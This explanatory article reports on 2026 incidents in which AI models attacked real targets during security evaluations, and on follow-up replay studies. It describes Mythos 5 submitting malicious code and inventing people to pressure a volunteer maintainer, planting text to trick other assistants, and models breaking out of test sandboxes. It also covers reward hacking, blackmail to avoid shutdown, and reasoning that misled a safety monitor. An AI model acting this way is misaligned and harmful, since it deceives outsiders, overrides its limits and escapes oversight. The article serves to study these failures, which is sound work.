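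Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real internet and 88% of replays with them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only the flat statement changed what it did, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

The reminder stated only that systems not named in the task were off limits, without addressing what was real. It worked well until the model had taken a few more steps of its own. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in all three incidents it studied closely.

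### Told that the target was a real person

The UK AI Security Institute's incident involved the same model, but here the internet connection was deliberately left open. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute counted 10 of 122 runs in which a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

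In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge of the project to accept it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI assistants into helping. The volunteer didn't accept the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm.

In its assessment, quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It judged its own four incidents less harshly, finding no concealment. The two judgements can be reconciled by considering who was deceived. In those four incidents the models hid nothing from their operators, while here the model lied to an outsider who had no way of knowing that an exercise was going on.

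The institute accepted part of the blame. According to Cyber Daily, the institute believes a setup error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The institute also hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with safety training not to manipulate people.

In August, the institute could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software regularly condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was live. They then let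 the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated world. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would hurt a real person and whether that was within the exercise.

After about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But it went on attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions in place.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from every replay when it had been given information but no order. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

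This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's replays, in which one plain sentence about the live internet stopped the upload. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put the sentence in the result the model had just received, whereas the institute's facts were in a long summary that also contained the model's plans for the attack. Both findings make sense if Mythos 5 gives most weight to what it read last and to what it is already doing. Nobody has yet tested the two placements side by side.

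There are other reasons for caution. The replays began when the model was about to attack, so they measure how hard it is to turn back, not how often a model would start an attack. The replayed world was also simulated, and a model that noticed this would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt, whatever was in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it suspected a simulation too often.

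Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all Claude models.

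### Staying out for different reasons

One incident could be a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
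| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% raise the same puzzle as the system in the locked room, on a smaller scale. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it couldn't. Judged by their attack counts, they are equally safe, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were lower or its skills greater. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

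The low figures for the newest Claude models are hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Its successors did this much more often. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and the institute says it can't confidently tell which.

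### Breaking out of a test

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, before Anthropic and the institute disclosed theirs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. The attack reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had to get past a barrier, whereas the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents found a connection that people had left open by mistake. This makes the OpenAI incident harder to explain as a misunderstanding about where the exercise ended.

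Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of this case to see whether its own models would do the same. The model got an exercise it could not complete honestly and a warning that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The researchers made the necessary steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of eight Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 attacked it in 38% of runs, but researchers had deliberately trained that version in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

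The ordinary models' clean record did not hold in other boxes. In a further set of simulated everyday programming and data tasks, a model could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Telling a model that a certain route will not count may therefore restrain it much better than a barrier that merely blocks its task, but the two sets of scenarios differ in too many other ways to be sure.

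### Does the belief make a system better or worse?

In another of Anthropic's tests, a simulated hacking exercise could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated examiner was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

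In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real. The newer models also did harm only after saying that their surroundings were a simulation.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

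These results are compatible if "this isn't real" can mean two different things. A model that thinks it is playing a hacking game has a reason to treat everyone it meets as part of the game, while one that thinks somebody has staged a temptation to judge it has a reason to behave. The replays of the institute's incident show both effects. Mythos 5 called the maintainer a simulated character and attacked him, while Opus 5.5 showed more awareness that its alignment might be under test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that such awareness generally led models not to attack.

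Both experiments, however, sorted runs by what the model had said and did not assign the belief at random. A model already inclined to attack may be more likely to write that the target is fake. The percentages would then look the same even if the belief had no effect.

### Which explanation fits best?

The most charitable explanation is that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. In the model of the database agent, a system that cares about people does harm when it is more than 90% sure that they are invented. Mythos 5 at one point estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The research model's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well, because it stopped when it recognised a real company.

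Mythos 5 did not act like a system that sincerely believed it was boxed. Such a system should attack less as evidence against the belief mounts, but in both sets of replays the model's statements changed while its actions stayed the same. When researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance of harming someone, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although the question contained no new evidence about the target. The model took back its earlier admission in 56% of such exchanges, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

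Mythos 5 does not seem to have been wholly indifferent to whether the internet was real. It stopped when told outright that the machine was live, and it produced many excuses, which an indifferent model wouldn't have needed. Anthropic did find five places where Mythos 5 responded to a sign that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way, and in one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". But none of the five remarks came while it was considering a harmful action.

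Mythos 5's invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated are the best evidence that this stated belief was not what drove its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

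Readings of Mythos 5's internal activity point slightly in the same direction. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into text produced a reading of "this is real". Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false output. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model may have reached a convenient conclusion without noticing, much as people can.

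Whether or not Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, saying so in its reasoning weakened oversight. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

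Both teams suspect that the models' reasoning leaned towards carrying on because training had rewarded them for finishing their tasks. The incidents support this explanation, since each model turned to outsiders when the exercise itself offered little prospect of success. The research model had lost its target, the early Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, Opus 4.7 had failed for 1,800 actions, and the institute's challenge had no apparent solution. The version of Opus 4.8 trained in exploitable settings also supports this explanation.

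The direct evidence from training is weaker. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. If the rewards were teaching this reasoning, the rate should have risen as training went on, but it didn't. Mythos 5 excused bad conduct as part of a simulation in about 0.025% of its episodes, mostly in flawed tasks where the intended solution wasn't available. In a separate test, more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic did not find a definite cause, and the institute's researchers call their own evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

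One set of replays more directly supports the idea that pressure to finish the task played a part. Anthropic told the research model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the task by giving a valid reason and would not be penalised. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target had disappeared. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.
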